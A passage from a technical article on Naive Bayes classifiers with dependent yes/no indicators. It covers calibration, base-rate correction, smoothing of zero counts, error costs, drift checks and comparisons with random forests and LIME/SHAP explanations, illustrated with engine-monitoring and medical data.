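If the second indicator is an exact copy of the first, the missing term equals $-w_1$, and including it would cancel the second count. In the fuel and temperature example, both weights are zero, so the missing term contains all the evidence. When $r$ is the same in both classes, the missing term is zero, so the dependence does no harm, however strong it is.

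*On the optimality of Naïve Bayes with dependent binary features* (Kuncheva, 2006) grew out of work on mad cow disease. Experts had estimated how often each clinical sign occurs in cattle with and without the disease. These estimates formed an activation table, but there were no records of individual animals to check it against.

Kuncheva proved that with two indicators and two equally common classes, Naive Bayes always chooses the best label if the indicators have the same covariance in both classes. Within each class, the covariance is the true probability that both indicators are on minus the product of their separate probabilities. If it equals $c$ in both classes, the true probability of "both on" in each class is the Naive Bayes product plus $c$, and adding the same amount to both products doesn't change which is larger. The other three combinations work the same way, with $c$ added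 or subtracted.

When the priors are unequal, the two amounts differ and the guarantee no longer holds. In 10,000 random problems with equal covariances but varying priors, Naive Bayes did worse than the best possible classifier in about 13 percent, and its error rate was only 0.18 percentage points too high on average. When the covariances could differ too, it did worse in 32 percent, and its error rate was 1.35 points too high on average over all the problems.

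The proof does not extend to three indicators. Even with equal priors and equal covariances for every pair, Naive Bayes mislabeled at least one of the eight combinations in 57 percent of random problems. The engine classifier has 23 indicators and unequal priors, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Right label, wrong probability

The best-known defense of Naive Bayes is that it can choose the correct label even when its probability estimate is badly wrong. Domingos and Pazzani give the example of a case whose true probability of belonging to class "+" is 0.51. If Naive Bayes estimates 0.99, it still chooses "+", which is the best choice any classifier could make for that case.

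They also show how much room this leaves. Suppose two classes are equally common, one indicator appears twice, and another is independent of it. Let $p$ be the probability of "+" given the repeated indicator alone, and $q$ the probability given the other one alone. The correct label is "+" when $q>1-p$. Naive Bayes chooses "+" when

$$q>\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

For $p=0.6$ the two cut-offs are 0.40 and 0.31, so the label is wrong only if $q$ lies between them. The two rules disagree in about a tenth of the area formed by all possible values of $p$ and $q$.

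Data gives this defense some support. Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5, a standard decision-tree program of the time, on 19 of 28 data sets and less accurate on the other nine. Many of the data sets had strongly dependent features, yet the average dependence explained only 4 percent of the variation in the difference in accuracy between the two methods. Domingos and Pazzani attribute part of this success to small samples. Naive Bayes estimates few numbers, so it estimates them fairly well, while a more flexible method can fit noise. In their simulations, it beat a rule-based version of C4.5 with up to about 1,000 training examples, even though only C4.5 could learn the underlying rules perfectly. The competing methods date from the 1990s, so these comparisons don't show how Naive Bayes would perform against a random forest.

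They also proved that the label is always right for some rules that violate independence. These include "all of these indicators are on" and "at least one of these is on", provided that the classifier was trained on every combination of indicators equally often. For some rules of the form "at least $m$ of $n$", the label is sometimes wrong. When the rule was "at least 8 of 25", for example, Naive Bayes also accepted cases with only six or seven indicators on.

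Shifting the log-odds corrects such errors. The program adds one constant, chosen on the training data, to the score of one class. On a data set of edible and poisonous mushrooms, this raised accuracy from 93.9 to 96.2 percent. The table remains almost as easy to read, since the constant works like a change in the prior and every row is unchanged.

The defense fails when indicators conflict and the evidence counted more than once outweighs the rest, as in the middle row of the nested example. It also fails when classes differ only in their combinations of indicators, and it doesn't apply when someone uses the probability itself. An operator who sees 0.99 may confirm an anomaly at once, but would probably want to look further at 0.51. Ranking alarms by urgency, or weighing the cost of an inspection against the risk of a failure, also requires accurate probabilities.

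### How far off the probabilities are

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 70 percent risk will have the disease. Garcia and colleagues measured it for their medical classifiers by fitting the line

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p},$$

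where $\hat p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the patient has the disease. Ideally the intercept $\alpha$ is 0 and the slope $\beta$ is 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between $\hat p$ and $y$, so lower is better. The second figure in each pair below is after a correction called beta calibration:

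| Data set | Predictors | Slope, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.53, 0.83 | 0.182, 0.172 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.16, 0.84 | 0.051, 0.043 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 0.50, 0.97 | 0.117, 0.108 |

If a classifier counted every piece of evidence $m$ times, the log-odds from that evidence would be $m$ times as large and, with equal priors, the slope would be $1/m$. The raw slopes are therefore what we would see if the classifiers had counted each piece of evidence about twice for diabetes and heart disease, and six times for breast cancer.

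In the worked example, the diabetes patient's posterior was 0.97. The fitted line gives a probability of about 0.83, which leaves the diagnosis unchanged but makes it nearly six times as likely to be wrong. In the breast cancer data, a posterior of 0.999 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.72.

The breast cancer classifier is also the best of the three at ranking patients, and its average predicted risk of 36.8 percent is close to the true rate of 37.3 percent. Neither check reveals its overconfidence, because overly high and overly low probabilities cancel out in the average, and stretching all the log-odds leaves the order of the patients unchanged.

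Repetition among the predictors is the likely cause. The 30 predictors include radius, perimeter and area, each in three versions. For the average values, the learned cut-offs are a radius of 15.0 mm, a perimeter of 98.7 mm and an area of 693.7 mm². A circle with a radius of 15 mm has a perimeter of 94 mm and an area of 707 mm², so the three indicators are practically the same test. When on, each indicator favors cancer by 23 to 27 to 1, and Naive Bayes multiplies the three to about 17,000 to 1.

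### Correcting the final number

Beta calibration leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its output. It learns three numbers from the training data and replaces $\hat p$ with a new probability $\tilde p$:

$$\ln\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=a\ln\hat p+b\ln(1-\hat p)+c.$$

Whether the weights of evidence still add up afterwards depends on $a$ and $b$. Let $L$ be the original log-odds, which is the sum of the prior term and all the weights. Since $\ln\hat p=L+\ln(1-\hat p)$, the right-hand side is equal to

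$$aL+(a+b)\ln(1-\hat p)+c.$$

If $b=-a$, the middle term vanishes. Every weight is then multiplied by $a$, and the explanation remains a sum. The bars in a bar chart would all be shorter but keep their proportions. This special case is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds. Temperature scaling, another common correction, also leaves out $c$.

Otherwise the middle term depends on all the indicators together, so no indicator has a fixed weight any more. For example, with $a=0.5$, $b=-1$ and $c=0$, an indicator with an original weight of 2 raises the corrected log-odds by 1.72 if the original log-odds were 0 before it was counted, but by only 1.05 if they were −4. Isotonic regression, which replaces the formula with a step function fitted to the data, has the same drawback. An operator can still see the original weights and the corrected probability, but can't get from the weights to the probability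 by adding.

Even the simple version makes the printed table harder to use. With $a=0.5$, a ratio of 94 to 1 counts as its square root, 9.7 to 1. The activation probabilities still describe the classes accurately, but anyone checking a decision with a calculator also needs to apply the correction.

A single correction also treats all evidence alike. Dividing every weight by four would be right for four copies of a U test, but it would also remove three quarters of the evidence from an F test that appears only once. Since these corrections normally keep the order of the cases, they can't fix a case that Naive Bayes ranked wrongly or detect a combination it missed. Fixing either problem requires a change inside the classifier.

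### Repairs inside the classifier

In *Discrete Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Bielza and Larrañaga (2014) order classifiers related to Naive Bayes by structural complexity. The table generally gets harder to read as the structure gets more complex.

The simplest repair is to drop redundant rows, as the engine papers do with their selection methods. This makes the table shorter and easier to read. But a near-copy usually contains a little evidence of its own, which is lost when its row is dropped, and dropping rows can't reveal a combination of indicators that the classifier missed.

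Merging turns two indicators into one feature with four values: both on, only the first, only the second, and neither. This can correct both errors. If the indicators are nested, one of the values is impossible, so the merged row has three cells per class, like the three states in the earlier example. "No change, weak change, strong change" is arguably easier to understand than two overlapping yes/no questions. Merging larger groups quickly becomes impractical because the number of cells doubles with each indicator. Merging all 14 U test rows could produce up to 16,384 cells per class, and most would have no training examples.

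It would seem natural to merge the most strongly dependent pair first, but this turns out to be a poor guide. Domingos and Pazzani compared it with choosing whichever merger most improved estimated accuracy on the training data. The figures are percentages of test cases classified correctly, with at most one merger:

| Data set | No merger | Most dependent pair | Pair chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
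| Chess endgames | 86.8 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
| Glass | 41.7 | 42.6 | 48.9 |
| Mushrooms | 94.0 | 93.4 | 97.4 |
| Diabetes | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.1 |

In an artificial problem, merging the two most dependent indicators lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 90.1 percent, while merging the two least dependent ones raised it to 96.9. The most dependent pair may have had little effect on the labels. Engineers can also do part of this merging by hand, for example by adding an indicator for "fuel flow and temperature disagree". It would get an ordinary row, with 0 for healthy engines and 1 for faulty ones.

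Feature weighting keeps all the rows and raises each indicator's factor to a power $v_j$, which multiplies its weight of evidence by $v_j$. Four identical copies with a power of 1/4 each together count as one indicator. The weights of evidence are still added, and the table needs only one more column, but a reader has to raise every ratio to its listed power. Weighting can't recover a combination of indicators that are informative together but have zero weight of evidence individually, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

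Choosing the powers is the difficult part. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Naive Bayes* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2026) bases them on each feature's mutual information with the class and also improves the estimates for rare values. Together, the two changes reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by 41 to 70 percent. But the features in those data sets have up to thousands of possible values, which makes estimation a serious problem in itself. Yes/no indicators with hundreds of examples per class would presumably gain less. Mutual information with the class also doesn't measure redundancy, so each of four identical indicators gets the same power it would get alone.

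Another approach puts an extra level between the indicators and the classes. In the *Digital Consciousness Model*, some of the correlated indicators feed into shared intermediate features, which limits their combined effect. For the engine, the intermediate question could be whether the signal's level has moved. If it has moved in 97 percent of jumps and 1 percent of normal signals, then even certainty that it has moved favors a jump over a normal signal by only 97 to 1, no matter how many U tests are on. An operator could read this as two short tables, one for each step. However, someone would have to define the intermediate questions and estimate their probabilities, and indicators that share a cause but feed into different questions would still count twice.

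One-dependence models allow each indicator to depend on the class and on one other indicator, its parent. In a tree-augmented Naive Bayes classifier, nearly every row of the table splits in two, one for when the parent is on and one for when it is off. The lenient indicator from the nested example would look like this, with the strict one as its parent:

| Lenient indicator on | No change | Jump |
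|---|---|---|
| If the strict one is on | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| If the strict one is off | 0.14 | 0.60 |

When the strict indicator is on, the lenient one has a ratio of 1 and correctly adds nothing. When only the lenient one is on, the two factors multiply to 0.86, the true ratio. The same structure also handles the fuel and temperature example, because each quantity predicts the class perfectly once the other is known. For the 23 engine indicators, the table would grow from 92 entries to 180. An operator would also have to look up the parent before reading a row, and an algorithm may choose parents that make no sense to an engineer.

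Averaged one-dependence estimators (AODE) avoid choosing a tree. The classifier builds one model per indicator, with that indicator as the parent of all the others, and averages the results. With 23 indicators, that means 23 models and 4,140 entries. Because the classifier adds up products from different models, its log-odds no longer split into a readable table with one weight per indicator.

*Learning complex conditional probabilities from data*, a page by the machine learning researcher Geoff Webb, lists a version of AODE with "subsumption resolution", which ignores a value that another observed value already implies. The same rule can be used with plain Naive Bayes, where it would remove the lenient indicator whenever the strict one is on, and the strict one whenever the lenient one is off. In the nested example, the ratios for "both on" and "both off" would then be exactly right, at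 80 and 0.09. The ratio for "only the lenient one on" would still be 1.24 instead of 0.86, since neither value implies the other. The activation table would not change, and the display could gray out the rows that don't count for the current signal.

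## Base rates, rare activations and the cost of errors

Even if all the indicators were independent, a reader could draw the wrong conclusion from a correct activation table. The table doesn't show how common each class is, how many signals each entry is based on, or how serious each kind of mistake is. Its entries can also go out of date.

### The same table in a healthy fleet

Half the signals in set A are anomalies, which gives the classifier plenty of examples of each fault, but anomalies are much rarer in a real fleet. Rabenoro and colleagues report that the CFM56-7B had 0.002 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 flight hours in 2013, or one per 500,000 hours. Early signs of a fault must be more common than shutdowns, since maintenance catches some faults before they cause one, but they are still rare. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three anomalies affects one signal in 10,000.

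In the earlier two-indicator decision, confu(2,3) was off, the F test was on, and the posterior of a variance shift was 86 percent. A million signals from the new fleet contain 100 variance shifts, and about 82 of them show this pattern. About 20,500 of the 999,700 normal signals, or 2 percent, also show it, so the posterior of a variance shift for the new fleet is 0.4 percent.

| Prior of each anomaly | Posterior of a variance shift | Posterior of no change |
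|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (set A) | 86.3% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 28.5% | 69.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 95.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The activation table is the same in all four rows, so the two indicators always multiply the odds of a variance shift against no change by 40. If the odds start at 1 to 3, a variance shift becomes very probable, but if they start at about 1 to 10,000, they only rise to about 1 to 250.

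Nobody has to retrain the classifier to correct this. If $\pi$ stands for the old priors and $\pi'$ for the new ones, the corrected odds are

$$\frac{P'(k\mid x)}{P'(l\mid x)}=\frac{P(k\mid x)}{P(l\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi'_k/\pi'_l}{\pi_k/\pi_l}.$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula for two classes. It requires that the distribution of signals within each class stay the same. Elkan also notes that a Bayesian classifier learns each class separately, so changing the mix of training examples changes only the priors. Training on a set that is half anomalies is therefore a sensible way to fill in the columns, as long as nobody uses its priors in the field.

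The prior should be next to the table, preferably as a number the operator can change. Choosing it takes judgment. Rzepiński (2023), in *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value*, describes an obese patient over 60 with typical chest pain, whose doctor will probably order an X-ray of the coronary arteries. The doctor may not order it for a 22-year-old with the same symptoms, because heart disease is much rarer at that age. For an engine, the comparison group could be the whole fleet, engines of the same age, or engines that fly the same routes. Two operators may choose different groups, but displaying the prior at least lets them see why their answers differ.

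Doctors can combine a prior and a likelihood ratio on paper with Fagan's nomogram, which dates from 1975. It has one scale each for the prior, the likelihood ratio and the posterior, and a straight line through the first two values crosses the third scale at the posterior. *Evolution of Fagan's Nomogram; a Commentary* (Abushouk, 2016) gives an example in which a prior of 18 percent and a ratio of 2.8 lead to a posterior of 38 percent. The chart squeezes together the high ratios, which are needed for rare disorders. A circular version from 2011 spaces them farther apart.

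One can also estimate the correction from data. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds one constant to the log-odds of every case, chosen so that the average corrected probability equals the share of positive cases in a small labeled sample. This would not work well for engines, because if three signals in 10,000 are anomalies, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which estimates the new mix of classes after deployment, warns that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. This is especially true of Naive Bayes, so maintenance records are probably the better source for the prior.

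### What a zero means

The last row of the engine table, for the indicator that separates trends from jumps, has entries of 0 for no change, 0 for a variance shift, 0.003 for a jump and 0.673 for a trend. When this indicator is on, the products for the first two classes are zero, regardless of the other 22 indicators.

In the most extreme case, it is the only indicator that is on. The other 22 then favor no change over a trend by about 10²¹ to 1, by the classifier's calculation. Dependence between indicators inflates that number enormously, but a single zero still should not be able to cancel it. *Text classification and Naive Bayes* (2009), a textbook chapter, says that such a zero cannot be "conditioned away". In its example, the word "WTO" occurs only in training documents about China, so the sentence "Britain is a member of the WTO" gets a probability of zero for the class "UK". The chapter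 attributes the zero to the training data, which are never large enough to show how often rare events happen.

A better prior does not help either. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that correcting the prior only rescales the probabilities, so a class with a probability of zero stays at zero.

The remedy mentioned earlier, adding one to the count and two to the total, is called Laplace smoothing. For an indicator that was on in $n$ of $N$ signals, it gives

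$$\hat p=\frac{n+1}{N+2},$$

as if there had been one more signal with the indicator on and one more with it off. The result depends heavily on $N$. Set A has 3,000 normal signals, but the classifier learned from only about 500 of them. The last column below gives the posterior of a trend when this indicator is on and nothing else is known, with each anomaly at one in 10,000.

| Normal signals with the indicator on | Estimate | Ratio of trend to no change | Posterior of a trend |
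|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3,000, no smoothing | 0 | infinite | 99.6% |
| 0 of 3,000, smoothed | 0.00033 | about 2,000 | 17% |
| 0 of 500, smoothed | 0.0020 | about 340 | 3% |

The last two rows differ only in how many normal signals were counted. Smoothing removes the false certainty, but the resulting number depends more on the sample size than on the engines. As a rule of thumb, if something never happened in $N$ trials, its probability is below about $3/N$ with 95 percent confidence. For 3,000 signals that is 0.1 percent, so the true ratio could be as low as 670 to 1. For 500 signals, it could be as low as 110 to 1.

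This also limits what we can prove with set A. An anomaly with a prior of one in 10,000 becomes more likely than not only if the evidence favors it by about 10,000 to 1. Even a pattern that occurs in every signal with the anomaly is strong enough evidence only if it occurs in fewer than one normal signal in 10,000. Confirming that would take about 30,000 normal signals without an occurrence, ten times as many as set A contains. Naive Bayes reaches much higher ratios by multiplying rows, but those ratios depend on the independence assumption rather than on observed counts.

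### Printing the counts

Small entries are a problem even when they are not zero, because they rest on very few signals. The indicator rateu(0.1) is on if the U test is positive in at least 10 percent of the windows. One of the two rows with that label has 0.00033333 under no change, which is one signal in 3,000. When this indicator is on, it favors a jump over no change by about 2,700 to 1. One more such signal under no change would have halved that ratio, and one fewer would have made it infinite.

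A 95 percent interval for this entry runs from about one in 120,000 to one in 540, so the ratio could be anywhere from 490 to more than 100,000. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small entry, because the entry for jumps in the same row, 906 of 1,000, is accurate to about two percentage points. The relative error of an entry based on a small count $n$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 50 percent for a count of 4 and 13 percent for the 62 normal signals that turn on the F test.

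Garcia and colleagues print the count next to each probability in their worked example and give 95 percent intervals in their summary tables. Some intervals are very wide. When one of the 30 breast cancer measurements is above its cut-off, the probability of cancer is 18 percent, with an interval from 6 to 71 percent. A reader who saw only the 18 percent would trust it too much.

The intervals come from resampling the data, which does not work when the count is zero. If none of the 3,000 signals turns the indicator on, no resample will either, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Printing the count instead, as "0 of 3,000", avoids this and takes up little space. It also shows that the two zeros in the last row come from different numbers of signals, since the one for variance shifts is based on only 1,000.

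### What each mistake costs

Even an accurate posterior doesn't settle what to do. Let $C_F$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $C_M$ the extra cost of missing a real anomaly compared with catching it. If $p$ is the probability of an anomaly, acting is worthwhile when $p\,C_M>(1-p)\,C_F$, or

$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

The threshold is 50 percent when both kinds of error have the same cost, but when the costs differ, it can be right to act as if the less probable class were true. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

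An operator has several possible actions, and each has its own threshold. Suppose that missing an anomaly costs 1,000 units. (All the costs here are invented.)

| Action | Cost if the engine is healthy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Operator studies the signal | 1 | 0.1% |
| Airline inspects the engine | 50 | 4.8% |
| Airline removes the engine | 400 | 29% |

In the fleet where each anomaly affects one signal in 10,000, the two-indicator signal has a 0.43 percent probability of being any kind of anomaly. The operator should study it but not yet recommend an inspection. A display showing only the label "no change" would have hidden this signal from the operator.

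For spam filters, by contrast, losing a legitimate message is worse than receiving an unwanted one. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested a filter with binary word indicators on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. In the strictest setting, blocking a legitimate message counted as much as missing 999 spam messages, so the filter blocked a message only if its estimated probability of being spam was above 99.9 percent.

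In its basic version, the filter caught 74 percent of the spam at this threshold. By the reported percentages, it blocked only two legitimate messages, but those two counted as 1,998 errors. Having no filter would have counted as 481 errors, so the filter was about four times worse than no filter. When a blocked legitimate message counted as only nine errors, the best version reduced the error total to about a quarter of the total without a filter. Androutsopoulos and colleagues suggest using nine for a filter that sends blocked messages back and asks the sender to use a private address. The operator who reviews engine alarms provides a similar safeguard, since a false alarm does much less harm if a person stops it before the airline acts on it.

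These thresholds assume that the probabilities are right, but Naive Bayes probabilities tend to be too extreme. Elkan therefore recommends finding the threshold by trial on labeled cases. When faults are rare, there may be too few cases to do this. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, observe that a classifier only has to be well calibrated near the thresholds in use. With the invented costs above, it would matter a great deal if a stated 5 percent were really 1 percent, but a stated 97 percent could really be 83 percent without affecting the decision.

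Accuracy, the measure used throughout the engine experiments, does not account for any of this. If three signals in 10,000 are anomalies, a program that always answers "no change" is 99.97 percent accurate but detects no anomalies. Rabenoro and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that accuracy "is not the best way" to evaluate a classifier for engine monitoring, because anomalies are rare and unscheduled maintenance is expensive for the airline.

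Accuracy can hide a high rate of false alarms. The version with all 810 indicators was 77 percent accurate on set A, but it labeled 30 percent of normal signals as anomalies and 4 percent of anomalies as normal. In a fleet with three anomalies per 10,000 signals, that would mean about a thousand false alarms for every real one. Using the right prior would remove many of the false alarms, but the classifier would also miss more anomalies. Flores and colleagues propose a score that averages the cost of errors over a range of plausible base rates, which would suit a manufacturer that doesn't know the exact rate of each fault.

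### When the table goes out of date

Androutsopoulos and colleagues mention that the products and common words in spam change over time. Engines and their sensors change too. If a fault becomes more common, only the prior is wrong. If a fault starts to look different, perhaps after a design change, its column is wrong. A new type of sensor can make whole rows wrong, including the entries for no change.

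An operator can check for this last problem without knowing the true class of any signal. Nearly all signals in a real fleet are normal, so each indicator should come on about as often as its "no change" entry predicts. In 10,000 recent signals, the F test should be on about 207 times, give or take 28. If it is on 400 times, something has changed. But the same check would miss a sharp rise in faults. If variance shifts rose from one to ten in 10,000 signals, the F test would be on only about seven more times.

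*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* applies a similar check to software that estimates patients' risks across the US Veterans Health Administration. It compares how common each input was in the first and last year of a period and treats a difference of 0.1 standard deviations as large. This limit is too lenient for rare indicators. The rateu(0.1) row with one activation in 3,000 would have to activate about 18 times as often to reach the limit, and by then its ratio for a jump against no change would have fallen from 2,700 to about 150.

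Another check is to add up the posteriors over some period and compare the total with the number of confirmed anomalies. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* made this comparison for a random forest that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioiodine treatment. In a new group of patients, only 61 cases occurred for every 100 predicted, although the forest still ranked the patients well. *Validation is not enough*, which followed several clinical systems after deployment, found that calibration got worse before ranking did. An operator who checks only whether the worst engines still rank highest may therefore notice the loss of calibration late.

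For engines, this check has two weaknesses. Operators mainly examine signals that raise an alarm, so the count of confirmed anomalies leaves out those the classifier missed. The check also needs probabilities that are accurate at the start, as *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* points out, and those from Naive Bayes often aren't, so someone would have to calibrate them first. Counting how often each indicator comes on requires neither confirmed anomalies nor calibrated probabilities.

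Missing data is also worth tracking. In *Validation is not enough*, missing and late inputs were more closely associated with worsening calibration than changes in the outcome's base rate were. Binary indicators make missing data easy to overlook. If a sensor stops reporting and the program records its indicators as off, Naive Bayes treats them as evidence that the engine is healthy. One version of Garcia and colleagues' diabetes classifier avoids this by leaving the factor for a missing measurement out of the product.

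Each entry in the table is a separate count, so after a change of sensor, engineers can recount only the affected rows. A few thousand healthy flights are enough for the "no change" column, but the other columns need new examples of each fault, which may take years to collect. Until then, those rows will mix new entries with old ones, so each entry needs a date as well as a count.

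## Random forests and other ensembles compared

A random forest avoids most of the problems that dependent indicators cause, because it never multiplies their probabilities. It classified the engine signals more accurately than Naive Bayes using the same yes/no indicators, but its rule is far too long to print in a table.

### How a forest decides

A small decision tree for the engine could start by checking confu(2,3), which detects a shift in level. If it is off, the tree checks the F test and returns "variance" if the test is on and "no change" if it is off. If confu(2,3) is on, the tree next checks confu(3,5), which separates trends from jumps. Real trees are larger, and a program builds them. At each branching point, the program chooses the indicator that best separates the classes among the training signals that reach that point.

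A forest consists of hundreds of trees, and the program makes them differ in two ways. It draws each tree's training sample with replacement, so 1,000 draws from 1,000 signals include only about 632 different ones. It also considers only a random subset of the indicators at each branching point, typically the square root of the total, or about 28 out of 810. The trees then make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out in the vote.

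An exact copy of an indicator does little harm in a tree. Once the tree splits on the original, all the signals in a branch have the same value for the copy, so the copy can't split them further or count twice. Nested indicators cause no trouble either. With the strict and lenient indicators from the earlier example, a tree sorts signals into the three possible states and uses the true class frequencies in each, so it gets the middle state right, where Naive Bayes pointed in the wrong direction.

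Trees can also use combinations of indicators. If a tree splits on fuel flow and then on exhaust temperature, the four groups separate healthy from faulty engines perfectly. But the program may not find this pair among hundreds of indicators, because neither indicator separates the classes at all on its own.

An indicator's effect in a forest depends on the values of the indicators checked before it in each tree, so a table with one row per indicator can't describe it. A forest of 200 trees with 50 endpoints each would contain 10,000 rules. An operator could follow any one of these rules, but each decision combines 200 of them, one from each tree.

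### What importance scores leave out

A forest can at least rank its indicators by importance. One common method shuffles an indicator's values among the signals and measures how much accuracy drops. Rabenoro and colleagues mention such measures as a way to identify the most useful indicators.

The scores don't show whether an active indicator is evidence for or against a fault, or which class it helps to detect. The F test and confu(2,3) could have equal scores, although the F test is needed to find variance shifts and confu(2,3) to find shifts in level. The scores are also the same for every engine, so they can't explain why the forest flagged a particular engine. The activation table is the same for every engine too, but it does show both direction and class, and the weights for a particular signal follow from it.

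Redundant indicators make the scores misleading. If a forest has 14 versions of the U test, shuffling one lowers accuracy only slightly because the trees can still use the other 13. All 14 may then look unimportant, even though the forest could not detect jumps without them. An auditor can avoid this by shuffling the whole group together.

### Accuracy on the engine signals

With all 810 indicators, the forest classified 93.5 percent of the test signals correctly on set A and 92.3 percent on set B. The best small Naive Bayes classifiers reached 89.1 and 88.1 percent, a little over four points lower on each set. On set A, that means the forest makes about 325 errors in 5,000 signals instead of 545, or 40 percent fewer.

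Rabenoro and colleagues break down the errors by class only for Naive Bayes, so it is unclear whether the forest's advantage comes mostly from fewer false alarms, fewer missed faults, or fewer mix-ups between jumps and trends. These improvements would have very different value to an airline.

The forest's accuracy stopped improving at roughly 25 to 30 indicators, not many more than Naive Bayes needs. This suggests that most of the forest's advantage comes from how it combines indicators.

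The earlier study, which only separated normal from abnormal signals, supports the same conclusion. Rabenoro and colleagues report 95.7 percent accuracy for a forest with 810 indicators and 94.4 percent with only ten. On that study's harder data set, which had skewed noise, the smaller forest did better, with 83.1 percent against 80.1. The larger one had classified all 1,000 of its training signals correctly, a sign that it had partly memorized them. So forests are not completely immune to superfluous indicators, though the evidence for harm is mixed. When each training signal was classified only by the trees that had not learned from it, the two forests were nearly equal, at 82.6 and 82.8 percent.

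An operator needs both a short list of indicators and a rule that is easy to follow. The ten-indicator forest has a short list, but its rule is hard to read. An engineer could print its answer to all 1,024 possible combinations of ten yes/no indicators, and anyone could look up a decision there, but the printout would not show the reason for it. Naive Bayes with the same ten indicators needs a table of only ten rows. With 810 indicators, its rule is still simple, but nobody would read the table.

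### Smaller margins on medical data

Garcia and colleagues compared their Naive Bayes classifiers with many other methods on the diabetes, breast cancer and heart disease data. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

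| Data set | Naive Bayes | Random forest | Single decision tree | Forest significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 1 of 4 comparisons |
| Breast cancer | 0.984 | 0.988 to 0.990 | 0.907 to 0.970 | 1 of 4 comparisons |
| Heart disease | 0.919 to 0.922 | 0.927 to 0.930 | 0.798 to 0.799 | 2 of 4 comparisons |

The ranges arise because the paper repeats the setups of several earlier studies, which prepared the data differently. The forest had the higher AUC in all twelve comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. The twelve comparisons use only three sets of patients, so they are not independent. Still, the forest probably has a small advantage that data sets of this size often can't confirm.

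Boosted ensembles, which add trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier trees, gave similar results. Gradient boosting reached 0.991 on breast cancer, significantly above Naive Bayes, and 0.922 on heart disease, equal to Naive Bayes.

A classifier that ranks cases better does not always label more of them correctly. In the diabetes comparison that the forest won, its AUC was 0.83 against 0.80, but a separate test found no significant difference in how many patients the two classifiers labelled correctly.

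The single trees did worse than Naive Bayes in most comparisons, often by a wide margin. A person can read a single tree, but the forest's accuracy depends on averaging many trees, which makes the forest unreadable.

### Explaining a forest afterwards

One can keep the forest and add a program that explains its decisions. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, work with any classifier because they only need its outputs.

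LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates thousands of altered versions of a case and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the outputs $f$ of the classifier. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),$$

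where $z$ runs over the altered versions, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to those that resemble the original case $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, described earlier for Naive Bayes. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of regression as LIME, but with a special set of weights and no penalty. It simulates a missing feature by filling in values from other cases.

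The fuel and temperature example shows that such an explanation can miss how features interact. Suppose a forest has learned the rule perfectly, so it outputs 1 for a faulty engine and 0 for a healthy one, and its average output is 0.5. In a faulty engine with high fuel flow and low temperature, knowing either quantity alone leaves the average at 0.5, and adding the other raises it to 1. Each quantity adds nothing if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so each gets a Shapley value of +0.25. In a healthy engine where both are high, each gets −0.25. High fuel flow counts for a fault in one engine and against it in the other. Both explanations add up correctly, but neither shows that the fault is a mismatch between the two quantities.

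### Tests against known weights

Researchers can check an explainer by applying it to a classifier whose true weights they know. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) tested LIME and SHAP this way on Naive Bayes and logistic regression, using 20 data sets. Their Naive Bayes assumed bell-shaped distributions for its features instead of using yes/no indicators. For each case, they compared the explainer's ranking of the features with the ranking by true contribution to the log-odds. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.55 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP on Naive Bayes, and 0.50 and 0.40 on logistic regression.

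The results varied greatly between data sets. On spam data, LIME's correlation for Naive Bayes was −0.26, so its ranking tended to be the wrong way round. Changing the feature scaling method also reduced LIME's average for logistic regression from 0.50 to 0.15, although it hardly affected the models' accuracy.

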